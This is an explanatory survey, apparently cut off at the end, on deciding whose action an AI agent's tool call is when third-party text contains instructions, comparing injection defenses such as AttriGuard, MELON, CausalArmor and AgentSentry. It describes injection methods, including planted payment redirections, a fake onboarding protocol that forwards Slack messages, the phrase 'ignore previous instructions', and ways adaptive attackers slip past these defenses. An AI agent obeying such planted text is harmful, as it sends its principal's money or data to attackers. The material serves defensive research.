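# Attributing an AI agent's actions to its principal when instructions come from a third party

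## What attributing an agent's action means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, which it calls to do something for someone. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses much the same definition. The agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. Everyone else whose text reaches the agent is a third party, such as the author of a web page, the sender of an email or the tradesman who wrote an invoice.

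Attribution means deciding whose action a tool call or output was. There is little to decide when all the instructions come from the principal. It gets harder when a third party's text also contains instructions, because the agent may carry them out with the principal's money and passwords. The principal may then say, truthfully or not, "I never asked for that", and a bank, a payee or a court has to work out whether to believe them.

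### How an agent comes to act

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that came by email. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and its tools, assembles the context: all the text the model receives before it chooses its next step. At this point the context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the user's request.
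2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a function with given arguments. Here the function is a search of the inbox for the plumber's email.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the result, including the full text of the invoice, to the context.
4. The model receives the longer context and outputs another tool call, this time for a payment, with a recipient account and an amount.
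5. The payment service returns a confirmation, the harness adds that to the context as well, and the model writes a closing message to the user. The message contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop as

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the context at step $t$, which consists of the user's task $T_u$, the agent's past actions $A$, and the observations $O$ that its tool calls have returned. The model $\pi$ samples the next action $A_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the whole context. Although the notation separates the task from the observations, the model receives them as one sequence of text, so a sentence in the invoice can shift the distribution just as a sentence from the user can.

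An indirect prompt injection (hereafter "injection") exploits this. A third party places instructions in content that the agent reads as data, which puts an altered observation $O'_t$ into the context. The same model, working in the same way, then produces an action that serves the third party. (In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types in the malicious text.) He et al. distinguish two forms. Some injections make the agent call a tool that the task never needed, as when a request to summarize emails ends in a money transfer. Others change only the arguments of a call that the task needed anyway. Altered arguments are harder to stop because a defender can block unneeded tools, but an agent that has to pay an invoice must have the payment tool.

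### How models judge who is speaking

Developers use role tags to label text as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. An agent should treat text under a tool tag as information, not as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models keep to these tags internally. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the tags and trained simple classifiers to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tag varied, the classifiers could learn only its effect. The researchers then put users' text from real conversations under a tool tag. If the tag determined how the models represented the text, its measured "Userness" should have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, because how the text sounded had more influence than its tag.

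Agents obeyed a malicious command more often when the model registered it more strongly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. One of the more effective wordings was a claim that the following text came from the user. This is a correlation, and wording that makes a command register as user text may also persuade in other ways, but the relation held after controlling for the role that the wording claimed. A related experiment provides stronger evidence: text that imitated a model's own reasoning got harmful requests through 61% of the time, compared with 10% for the same argument in a different style. The internal measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters,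 so it is unclear how far they apply to the largest systems.

The usual remedy inside the model is to train it to rank instructions by source. In this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool output. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. On average, the models followed the higher-ranking instruction 84.6% of the time when a user contradicted the system prompt, but only 69.6% of the time when tool output contradicted the user. Scores varied widely in the second case, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%.

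For payments, the most useful part of the test is McCauley and colleagues' distinction between permission to perform an operation at all and permission for its particular arguments and targets. The models upheld both kinds of permission about equally well against injected text, at 77.7% and 76.7%. Adding a detailed warning about injections to the system prompt greatly helped some models (Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%) but did not help Qwen 3 235B.

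Even the perfect score deserves caution, because the test drew its injections from fixed templates, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers reached success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark results.

Training methods are still improving. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases in which two messages set wholly different goals. They built 9,544 such cases from small, unusual text-processing tasks. For example, the system message might ask the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should wrap the user's instruction in tags without following it. Training on these examples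 raised conflict resistance (performance under conflict as a share of performance without it) by 34.3 points for one small model and 19.4 for another, on benchmarks that included injections in tool output. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks tuned against the newly trained models, so it is not known whether the gain would hold against them.

Ranking by source has another weakness, which better training would not fix. It gives all tool output the same rank, whether it is the invoice the user wants paid or spam in the same inbox. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes replacing the few fixed roles with a numbered privilege level for each instruction, but someone still has to assign the numbers. An agent also can't ignore every low-ranking instruction. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that such an instruction may agree with the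 user's task. For example, a plumber's request to "please quote invoice 118 with your payment" is a third party's instruction inside tool output, but almost any user would want the agent to follow it.

Injection is therefore likely to persist. Writing for Google's generative-AI security team, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem to solve once and move on from.

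### Injections on the open web

People are already planting such text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for some 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and excluded tutorials and news articles that only discuss them. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the total to roughly 15,400. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as headers and comments.

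Khodayari and colleagues counted only 13 of these injections that tried to extract data, against 8,894 that tried to disrupt the system reading them, mostly by making it output garbage. Several thousand were defensive, written by site owners to forbid AI systems from reusing personal information or to trick bots into revealing themselves. The injections seldom worked in a test where 13 models summarized pages containing 100 of them. Small models given plain text complied 8% of the time, and the proprietary models 0.6% overall. The models had no tools to act with, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a full agent would comply.

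The count is also a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses injections that avoid them. One example, from He and colleagues, is a paragraph presented as company policy, in which a "post-onboarding protocol" requires the agent to send all Slack messages to an outside address. Web crawls also don't reach email, which is how most invoices are sent.

Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections in successive snapshots of the same public archive had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It judged most of them unsophisticated, the work of individuals running pranks or experiments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a news report from the same month, describes a case closer to the plumber's invoice. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint had found a payload with a fully specified PayPal transaction and step-by-step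 instructions for agents able to make payments. The report doesn't mention any agent that carried out the transaction.

### One payment, four histories

The plumber's invoice can go four ways.

- Case A: the user gives the agent the plumber's account number along with the request, and the agent pays that account.
- Case B: the user says only "pay the plumber's invoice", and the agent takes the account number printed on it.
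- Case C: a line in the invoice tells any AI system reading it to send the money to a different account, and the agent does so. The line may be the work of a dishonest plumber or of someone who tampered with the file.
- Case D: the invoice contains no such line, but the agent makes a mistake, for instance by copying the account number from another supplier's invoice in the same inbox.

The bank's record of the payment may look alike in all four cases. It shows the user's account, the agent's login, an amount, a time and the recipient's account number. The recipient's number can differ from case to case, but an investigator can't tell from it whose text the agent took it from. An unfamiliar recipient doesn't prove much either. If the plumber has just changed banks, an honest payment in case B goes to an account the user has never paid before, as in case C.

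Arguments about such payments tend to run together four questions that have different answers.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which account ran the agent? | The user's | The user's | The user's | The user's |
| What shaped the choice of recipient? | The user's request | Information in the invoice | An instruction in the invoice | The agent's error |
| Did the user authorize this payment? | Yes | Yes, if "pay the invoice" covers the account printed on it | No | No |
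| Who must answer for it? | The user | The user, unless the invoice is a forgery | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |

The top row is the same in every case, so knowing whose login the agent used cannot separate an honest payment from a hijacked one. The middle rows do not always change together. In case B, a third party's text determined where the money went, but the payment was still what the user wanted. In case D, no outside instruction was involved, yet the payment was not what the user wanted. Influence, the degree to which a piece of the context changed what the agent did, is therefore distinct from authorization, the principal's permission for an action with its target and limits. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* also holds that causal influence alone does not determine which instruction governs. It adds that permission can be narrow, so a source that may direct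 a task does not necessarily have the power to amend or cancel it.

Permission can also be very wide. He and colleagues consider a user who tells an agent to "complete the to-do list in this file" when strangers can edit the file. The user has arguably asked for whatever a stranger adds. A user who tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English and Bob otherwise gives narrower permission. The page's content may determine whether Alice or Bob gets the email, but if its text gets the agent to write to Carol, that goes beyond what the user left open. Case B resembles the choice between Alice and Bob, and case C resembles Carol. Much depends on how one reads a short request.

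The bottom row concerns responsibility, which the other three rows do not settle. In Case D, nobody acted maliciously, but someone still bears the loss. The Frontier Model Forum says developers, deployers, tool providers and users share responsibility for the security of agents. That is a sensible division of labor, but it leaves open whom a user who has lost several hundred dollars should ask for the money.

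### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described this puzzle before language models existed, in a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a license to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the customers' billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler's license covered that file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

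Hardy struggles to blame anyone. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler was given its license. Checking for forbidden names would not have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some users were allowed to write there. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its license, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

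Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for the output file, and someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

Security engineers use "confused deputy", a term from this story, to mean a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. The agent in case C is one. Its access to the user's bank account corresponds to the compiler's license, the account number in the planted line corresponds to the file name, and the bank checks only the access. Case D is not an instance, since nobody tricked the agent. Agents are harder to deal with than the compiler because text that reaches an agent can change which operation it performs, whereas the user at Tymshare could choose only where the compiler's output went. Hardy's solution fits case A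 better than case B. A user who knows the plumber's account can give the agent permission to pay only that account, but a user who relies on the invoice for the number can't make the permission that specific.

### Four views

Four views compete over what decides whose action a tool call was.

- On the causal view, which He and colleagues build into a defense, the action is the principal's if the principal's request drove it and the third party's if planted text did.
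- On the authorization view, the action is the principal's if the principal permitted it, with that target and within those limits, whatever shaped the agent's choice.
- On the credential view, the action belongs to whoever signed the delegation, the grant of limited authority, under which the agent carried it out.
- On the legal view, the law should assign the action to whoever uses the agent, even when a stranger's text set it off.

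## The view that the cause of an action decides whose it is

An agent ordinarily acts because the user asked for something, and outside text supplies the facts it needs. When the agent pays the plumber in case B, the invoice supplies only the account number. In an injection such as case C, the outside text also supplies the goal, and the user's request does little more than lead the agent to open the file. On the causal view, this difference decides whose action the payment was.

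The main argument for the view is that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly, but any injection that works must make the agent do something it would not otherwise have done. A test that measures this effect should therefore catch new wordings as well as old ones. He et al. make this argument against defenses that inspect text for signs of an attack. Their fake onboarding protocol got past PromptArmor, a defense that uses a language model to strip out injected instructions.

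Supporters of the causal view use counterfactual tests, in which they rerun a step with part of the context removed or weakened and check whether the agent still does the same thing. Asking the agent why it acted would be simpler, but they don't rely on its answer because a hijacked agent can invent a justification. Judging whether the action looks reasonable is also unreliable, because an attacker can write that a transfer is "required" to complete the user's task.

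### AgentDojo

Most of the evidence for these tests comes from AgentDojo, a simulated environment released in 2024. An agent does tasks in four settings (banking, Slack, travel and an office workspace) with 70 tools. Each security case combines a user's task with an attacker's task placed in the tool output. The benchmark originally had 629 such cases and now has 949. A program checks the agent's tool calls, and where possible the final state of the environment, to see which of the two tasks the agent completed.

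This gives an attack success rate and a utility score, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. The standard injections are static, which means the attacker writes them in advance from a template. Some templates contain a command to ignore previous instructions. More effective ones are written to look like a message from the user or include the exact tool names and arguments for the attack. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text after each failure.

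### AttriGuard: weakening the outside text

AttriGuard, the defense that He and colleagues built, sorts each proposed tool call into one of two classes. A call is "intent-supported" if the user's task and the work so far justify it. It is "observation-driven" if it needs influence from outside text beyond what the user's task warrants. To make this measurable, they define the control effect of the outside text on a call $c$ at step $t$:

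$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call in its actual context, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability in an idealized context where outside text still provides facts but can't steer the agent. If a payment has a probability of 0.8 in the actual context and 0.7 in the idealized one, the control effect is only 0.13 (using natural logarithms). If the idealized probability is instead 0.008, the effect is 4.6, and the outside text probably controlled the call.

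Nobody can construct the idealized context exactly. Removing just the phrases that drove a particular payment would require knowing already what drove it. AttriGuard therefore weakens all outside text in the same way, before it considers any particular call. The aim is to reduce what He and colleagues call control potency, the overall distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the agent's likely next calls with and without steering. AttriGuard computes neither quantity while the agent runs, because commercial models generally don't expose the necessary probabilities. It uses a yes-or-no substitute:

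1. The agent proposes a tool call from its full context, and AttriGuard holds the call back.
2. A helper model rewrites the latest tool output in a weaker form and adds it to the weakened versions of earlier outputs.
3. The same agent chooses its next step again, with the user's request and its own past actions unchanged but the weakened outputs in place of the originals.
4. AttriGuard checks whether the proposed call, or one close enough to it, appears in this replay.
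5. If it does, AttriGuard executes the call. If not, it returns an empty result with a warning and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

Keeping past actions fixed matters because two runs of an agent can diverge for harmless reasons. One might search the inbox before opening the calendar while the other does the reverse, and after several steps their calls would no longer match. With the history fixed, a difference at the current step is more likely to come from the change in the outside text.

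The weakening has three levels, each adding to the one before. Level 1 turns structured data into plain prose, since text in the format of a tool call can prompt an agent to make one. Level 2 also turns commands into reports, so that "send the money to account X" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the money should go to account X. Level 3 also plays down reasons, such as a claim that the payment is necessary. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time at level 1 and never at levels 2 and 3. The agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks as the weakening increased, with 76% at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 68% at level 3. He and colleagues used level 2 for their main experiments.

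The weakened text is used only for checking. When the agent worked from it directly, utility fell to 62%, probably because the rewriting lost details that the tools needed.

To compare calls, AttriGuard looks for a call to the same function in the replay. If one has the same arguments, the proposed call is allowed. If only the arguments differ, another language model checks whether the proposed call is still consistent with the user's task. This prevents a slightly different email summary from counting as an attack, but the test is no longer purely causal, because asking whether a call is consistent with a request is close to asking what the request permits. The phrase "beyond what the user's task warrants" in the definition raises a similar question, so even AttriGuard does not rely on cause alone.

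He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on AgentDojo and a smaller sample from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. They left out cases where the user had handed the decision over to outside content. No static attack succeeded against AttriGuard, and they put the typical loss of utility at about 3%. The agent used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long. CaMeL, a defense that plans the whole task before the agent reads any outside text, also stopped every static attack on AgentDojo. On Gemini, the agent completed 38% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, 67% with AttriGuard and 58% with no defense. Since it did better with AttriGuard than with no defense, a good part of such differences may be noise or a side effect of the setup.

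In the harder, adaptive test, the attacker knew how the defense worked, could see which calls it blocked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded in 6.6% of cases with AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for three other defenses. Attacks on Llama succeeded in 9.8% of cases with AttriGuard, compared with 24.6% to 55.7% for the others. The samples are small, so the 6.6% result, which is four cases out of 61, is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%. Still, raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes against AttriGuard.

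In every successful attack, the goal was to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker had reduced the injection to a hint that more information was available there. Following a link looked like a natural part of the user's task, so the call survived the replay. He et al. acknowledge that AttriGuard offers no guarantee, because the agent still reads outside text while it plans.

### MELON: hiding the user's request

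An earlier defense, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), runs the test in the opposite direction by hiding the user's request and keeping the outside text. If the agent still makes much the same tool call, the request can't have caused it, and MELON reports an attack.

Deleting the request didn't work well, because an agent given only tool outputs tends to invent plausible calls. MELON instead replaces the request with a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools. It also stores every call from the hidden-request run. An injected agent that sees the request may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's, while the agent in the hidden-request run has no other task and starts the attacker's at once. Matching calls can therefore occur at different steps in the two runs, and MELON would miss them without the store.

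Combined with a defense that adds to the prompt, MELON reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 0.32% while the agent completed 68.72% of its tasks. But in tests by He and colleagues, MELON failed against 82.0% of adaptive attacks, although no more than 1% of static attacks had beaten it on the same model. One possible weakness is that an attacker can make an injection depend on the user's task, for instance by addressing it only to agents that are paying an invoice. When MELON hides the user's request, the agent might then ignore the injection, and MELON would find no matching call.

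### CausalArmor: comparing the user with each source

AttriGuard and MELON each change one side of the context. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure both sides and compare them. Their method removes the user's request and each untrusted tool result in turn and records how far the probability of the proposed action falls. For a piece of context $X$ and an action $Y$ in context $C_t$, the score is

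$$\Delta_X(Y; C_t) = \log \frac{P(Y \mid C_t)}{P(Y \mid C_t \setminus X)}$$

where $C_t \setminus X$ is the context without $X$. CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in $Y$, so that long and short actions are comparable, and writes the result as $\bar\Delta_X$. It flags an untrusted source $S$ when

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ is a margin. At the default setting, $\tau = 0$, a source is flagged if it had more influence than the user did. A larger $\tau$ makes the system more suspicious.

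The table applies this to three of the invoice cases, using invented probabilities and a 20-token tool call. In case A, we assume the user also stated the amount.

| | Probability in full context | Without the request | Without the invoice | User's score | Invoice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (user gives the account) | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.340 | 0.020 |
| Case B (account printed on the invoice) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.225 | 0.570 |
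| Case C (planted instruction) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.334 |

CausalArmor would correctly pass case A and flag case C, but it would also flag the honest payment in case B. An agent can hardly guess an account number, so removing the only document that contains it makes the exact call almost impossible. With these numbers, no choice of margin separates case B from case C. The user's score is near zero only in case C, but Kim and colleagues decline to use a low user score as a warning sign by itself, because a merely confused agent can produce one too.

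When CausalArmor flags a text, it has another model remove the instructions and keep the facts. It also deletes the agent's reasoning after that text, which may already reflect the attacker's goal. The agent then chooses again, so a flag does not itself block the payment. In case B the agent could still find the account number and pay the plumber, so a false alarm would waste some time and money but perhaps do nothing worse.

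CausalArmor runs this check only when the agent proposes a "privileged" action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It uses a small model to measure influence, since providers of large models often don't release the probabilities. This assumes that text influences the small and large models in similar ways. Kim and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.94 between models that differ tenfold in size, and in their own tests small models above about 12 billion parameters detected nearly all attacks.

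On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time on average across models and attack types, or 1.75% when the agent's earlier reasoning was left in place. DoomArena is a harder benchmark in which a language model watches the conversation and tailors its injections to it. On that benchmark, CausalArmor cut attack success on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.65%, while the agent's utility fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

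Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the risk. Over $T$ steps with $|\mathcal{Y}_{mal}|$ harmful tools available,

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{mal}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when there is no outside text, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the cleaned text favors the right action over a harmful one. Both must be positive. With ten steps and five harmful tools, a combined value of 10 limits the risk to about 0.2%. A combined value of 3 gives a bound of 2.5, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. The proof assumes that the cleaning works, but an attacker would try to defeat it.

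### AgentSentry: rerunning each tool return

An injection doesn't have to take effect at once. The agent may read it early, carry on with the user's task for several steps and act on it later. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, therefore check the agent each time a tool returns something, before it takes its next action. They run the step under up to four conditions, without executing any tool calls:

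| | Original tool output | Cleaned tool output |
|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | What does the agent propose? | Does it still propose the same action? |
| **Audit prompt** | Does the text try to direct the agent, and to do what? | Is that direction gone? |

The audit prompt replaces the user's request and has the model quote any passage that tries to control the agent. AgentSentry locates those passages in the tool output and removes them, leaving the rest. It then calculates two main scores:

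$$S^L = \hat p_{\text{request, original}}(a) - \hat p_{\text{request, cleaned}}(a)$$

$$S^M = \hat p_{\text{audit, original}}(a') - \hat p_{\text{audit, cleaned}}(a')$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent is about to take, $a'$ is the action that the audit prompt drew out of the text, and $\hat p$ is the share of runs that produce it. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are positive, if the evidence shifts from the user to the outside text over three tool returns, or if the agent proposes an action that an earlier audit traced to planted text.

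Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a user wanted to schedule a lunch, but a calendar entry told the agent to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the evidence. The audit prompt had already exposed this instruction after the first two tool returns, when the agent proposed looking up a contact and creating the lunch event. The agent still proposed both actions when AgentSentry removed the planted text, so AgentSentry raised no alarm. After the third return, the agent proposed reading the unread email. It no longer proposed this when the planted text was removed, so AgentSentry raised the alarm. The agent then continued from the cleaned text and scheduled the lunch. This method applies the causal view more precisely than a search for suspicious text would, because the injection was in the context throughout but caused only the third proposed action.

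AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, which puts the true success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. The agents completed 76.1% of their tasks on average while under attack, and AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Much of the benefit came from continuing the task after an alarm. A version that stopped at the alarm was just as secure in the workspace tasks on Qwen3-Max, but it completed 55% of tasks under attack instead of 92%. Harmless tasks took 2.2 times as long with the full system.

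The same study also tested the competing defenses. Attacks succeeded against AttriGuard 1.5% to 7.3% of the time, depending on the model, and it intervened wrongly in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. Attacks succeeded against CausalArmor about 12% to 13% of the time, and it intervened wrongly in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. Both defenses did much worse than in their developers' own tests. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in their own system and used different models, so their results don't show that the original ones were wrong, but they do suggest that near-zero rates depend a good deal on the setup. CausalArmor's high rate of false alarms is also what one would expect if many ordinary tasks resemble case B.

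AgentSentry did less well when its developers made the test harder. They built 96 longer tasks in which the attack was delayed, stored in the agent's memory or spread over several documents, and 11 of the attacks succeeded. They also wrote attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanisms. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, AgentSentry stopped 17. In the other two, a false recipient appeared as ordinary data, with no instruction attached.

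### Scoring components and sentences

The defenses above have to decide quickly whether to let a call through. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, instead try to explain an action that an agent has already taken, whether or not anything went wrong. They divide the run into components, such as the user's message, a tool result or a retrieved memory, and reveal these to the model one at a time. After each component $C_i$ they measure the log-probability of the final action $a_T$. The component's score is the gain it brings:

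$$g_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

Within the components that score highest, they then rate each sentence $s$ by adding two quantities. "Drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when they remove the sentence, which indicates whether the sentence was necessary. "Hold" is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full context, which indicates whether the sentence was sufficient. The full-context terms cancel in the sum:

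$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s)$$

The score thus compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs they had constructed for Llama 3.1 70B. In one, the user asked the agent to read an email, and an injection in the email made it send the user's Amazon address to a stranger. The tool result containing the email scored highest among the components, and the injected command scored highest among the sentences. In a harmless run, where the user asked two questions about a document, both the request and the document scored high. These results fit the causal view, which predicts that the user and the outside text share influence in harmless runs and that the outside text dominates in an attack.

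Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and Qian and colleagues kept only the sentences on which all five agreed. The top-ranked sentence was among these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only removes sentences. Eight runs are too few to establish that one method is better. The annotators' choices may also be wrong, since they judged what looked like the cause and had no independent way to check.

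In another of their examples, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund. The scores pointed to a stored memory in which earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The customer hadn't asked for a refund and nobody had planted an instruction, so the case doesn't fit the contest between user and attacker, and finding the cause doesn't show whose action the refund was.

### How the tests read the invoice cases

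None of these studies ran the four invoice cases, but their designs suggest how the tests would classify each payment.

| | Case A: user gives the account | Case B: account from the invoice | Case C: planted instruction | Case D: agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | User's | User's | Outside text's | Depends on whether the agent repeats the mistake |
| MELON | User's | User's, if the invoice alone doesn't trigger a payment | Outside text's | Probably user's |
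| CausalArmor | User's | Probably outside text's | Outside text's | Probably outside text's |
| AgentSentry | User's | User's | Outside text's | Probably user's |

In Case B, the result depends on how the test changes the outside text. AttriGuard and AgentSentry are designed to preserve facts and remove only what steers the agent, so the account number remains and the agent still makes the payment. CausalArmor's measurement removes the whole document, so it can't distinguish a needed fact from a command.

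The tests have only two possible results, and neither is right for case D. Suppose the agent copied the account number from another supplier's invoice. Removing that invoice would prevent the mistake, so CausalArmor would trace the payment to an outside source, although the supplier did nothing wrong. AttriGuard would approve the payment if the agent repeated the mistake in the replay, and would otherwise treat the payment as an attack. The user might then receive a report of an injection when the agent had only made a mistake.

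In case C, a forger could also replace the account number printed on the invoice instead of adding an instruction. The agent would then read the invoice and pay the account on it, exactly as it does in case B. AttriGuard and AgentSentry would probably let the payment through, and the two attacks that beat AgentSentry worked this way. CausalArmor might flag the invoice, but its cleaning step would have no instruction to remove. The payment has the same cause as in case B, a request from the user and a number from the invoice. The cases differ in whether the number is genuine, which rerunning the agent cannot establish.

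### Chance

A removal test compares what an agent did with what it would have done, but an agent can act differently from one run to the next even when nothing has changed. He et al. set their models to be as predictable as possible and still found occasional differences between runs, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different versions or machines.

Suppose an agent makes a certain payment 70% of the time, whatever the invoice contains. If it proposes the payment once and AttriGuard replays the step once, there is a 30% chance that the payment will be missing from the replay and AttriGuard will wrongly attribute it to the invoice. More runs would help, but telling a probability of 90% from one of 70% takes roughly 60 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards. AgentSentry, as tested, used one run per condition, so its scores are based on single outcomes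 and are not estimates of a probability.

False alarms also become more likely over a long task. If each legitimate call has a 98% chance of passing the test, a task with 18 calls has only about a 70% chance of finishing without a false alarm. Some of AgentDojo's travel tasks are that long, and AttriGuard reduced the utility of Llama 3.3 70B on the travel tasks by about 20%. He and colleagues attribute this to the model's unstable behavior over long tasks. They suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

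CausalArmor avoids this kind of sampling error by working with probabilities directly. In exchange, it normally measures the probabilities of a different, smaller model.

### Redundant causes

The other complication would remain even if agents were perfectly predictable. If two people each set fire to a house and either fire alone would have destroyed it, the house would still have been destroyed without one of them. Neither fire would therefore count as a cause under a test that removes one cause at a time.

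An attacker can exploit this by planting the same instruction in two emails. Say the agent makes the attacker's payment with probability 0.80 when it reads both, 0.78 when it reads either one and 0.001 when it reads neither. Removing one email lowers the log-probability of the payment by only 0.025. If removing the user's request lowers it by 0.29, as in the earlier example, CausalArmor would rank the user's request as more influential than either email and let the payment through. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may spread their influence over several sources for this reason. Testing every combination would solve the problem in principle, but ten sources have 1,024 combinations.

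Duplicated instructions are less of a problem for AttriGuard, since it weakens all outside text at once. They are more of a problem for the component scores of Qian and colleagues, because the copy the agent read first gets the credit. Their sentence scores handle duplicates better. Suppose each of two copies alone would produce the payment with probability 0.5. Each copy then scores about −0.4, while an irrelevant sentence that alone would produce the payment with probability 0.0001 scores about −9. The copies still rank at the top, even though removing either one changes almost nothing.

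Overlap between the user's instructions and the outside text is harder to deal with. The hint about the website got past AttriGuard because the user's task was already enough to make the agent follow a link. The attacker wanted the visit and arranged for the link to be there, but no test of whether the agent needed steering would have flagged the visit. An honest payment can raise a similar problem. If the user gives the plumber's account number and the invoice prints the same one, the agent could have taken it from either, and a test that removes each source in turn may find that neither was necessary. The payment is still plainly the user's, because the user asked for it.

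## The view that authorization decides, whatever shaped the action

In case B, the user relied on the invoice for the amount and the account number. On the authorization view, the payment is still the user's action as long as its recipient and amount fall within what the user permitted.

People delegate tasks partly because they don't have every detail to hand. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The user doesn't know the file's identifier, so the agent has to take it from a search result. Suppose the same result also asks for a copy to go to an outside address. Both items come from outside text and both may shape the agent's next call, but the identifier only fills in a detail of something the user permitted, whereas the second recipient would need a permission that the user never gave.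 The paper calls the first "runtime instantiation" and the second "authority expansion", and writes the general point as

$$\text{Induced}(c_t, O_i) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$$

Here $c_t$ is the proposed call, $O_i$ is an earlier tool output, $U$ is the user's request and $X_{<t}$ is the run so far. Outside text can prompt a call, but that makes the call neither permitted nor forbidden. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation page. This instruction comes from a third party, but the agent must follow it to do what the user asked.

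The view also gives a clear answer in case D, which the causal tests could not classify. The money went to someone other than the plumber, so the user did not authorize the payment, and nobody has to find out whether an attacker or a mistake caused it.

The hard part is turning a short request into limits that a computer can check.

### Labels for where a value came from

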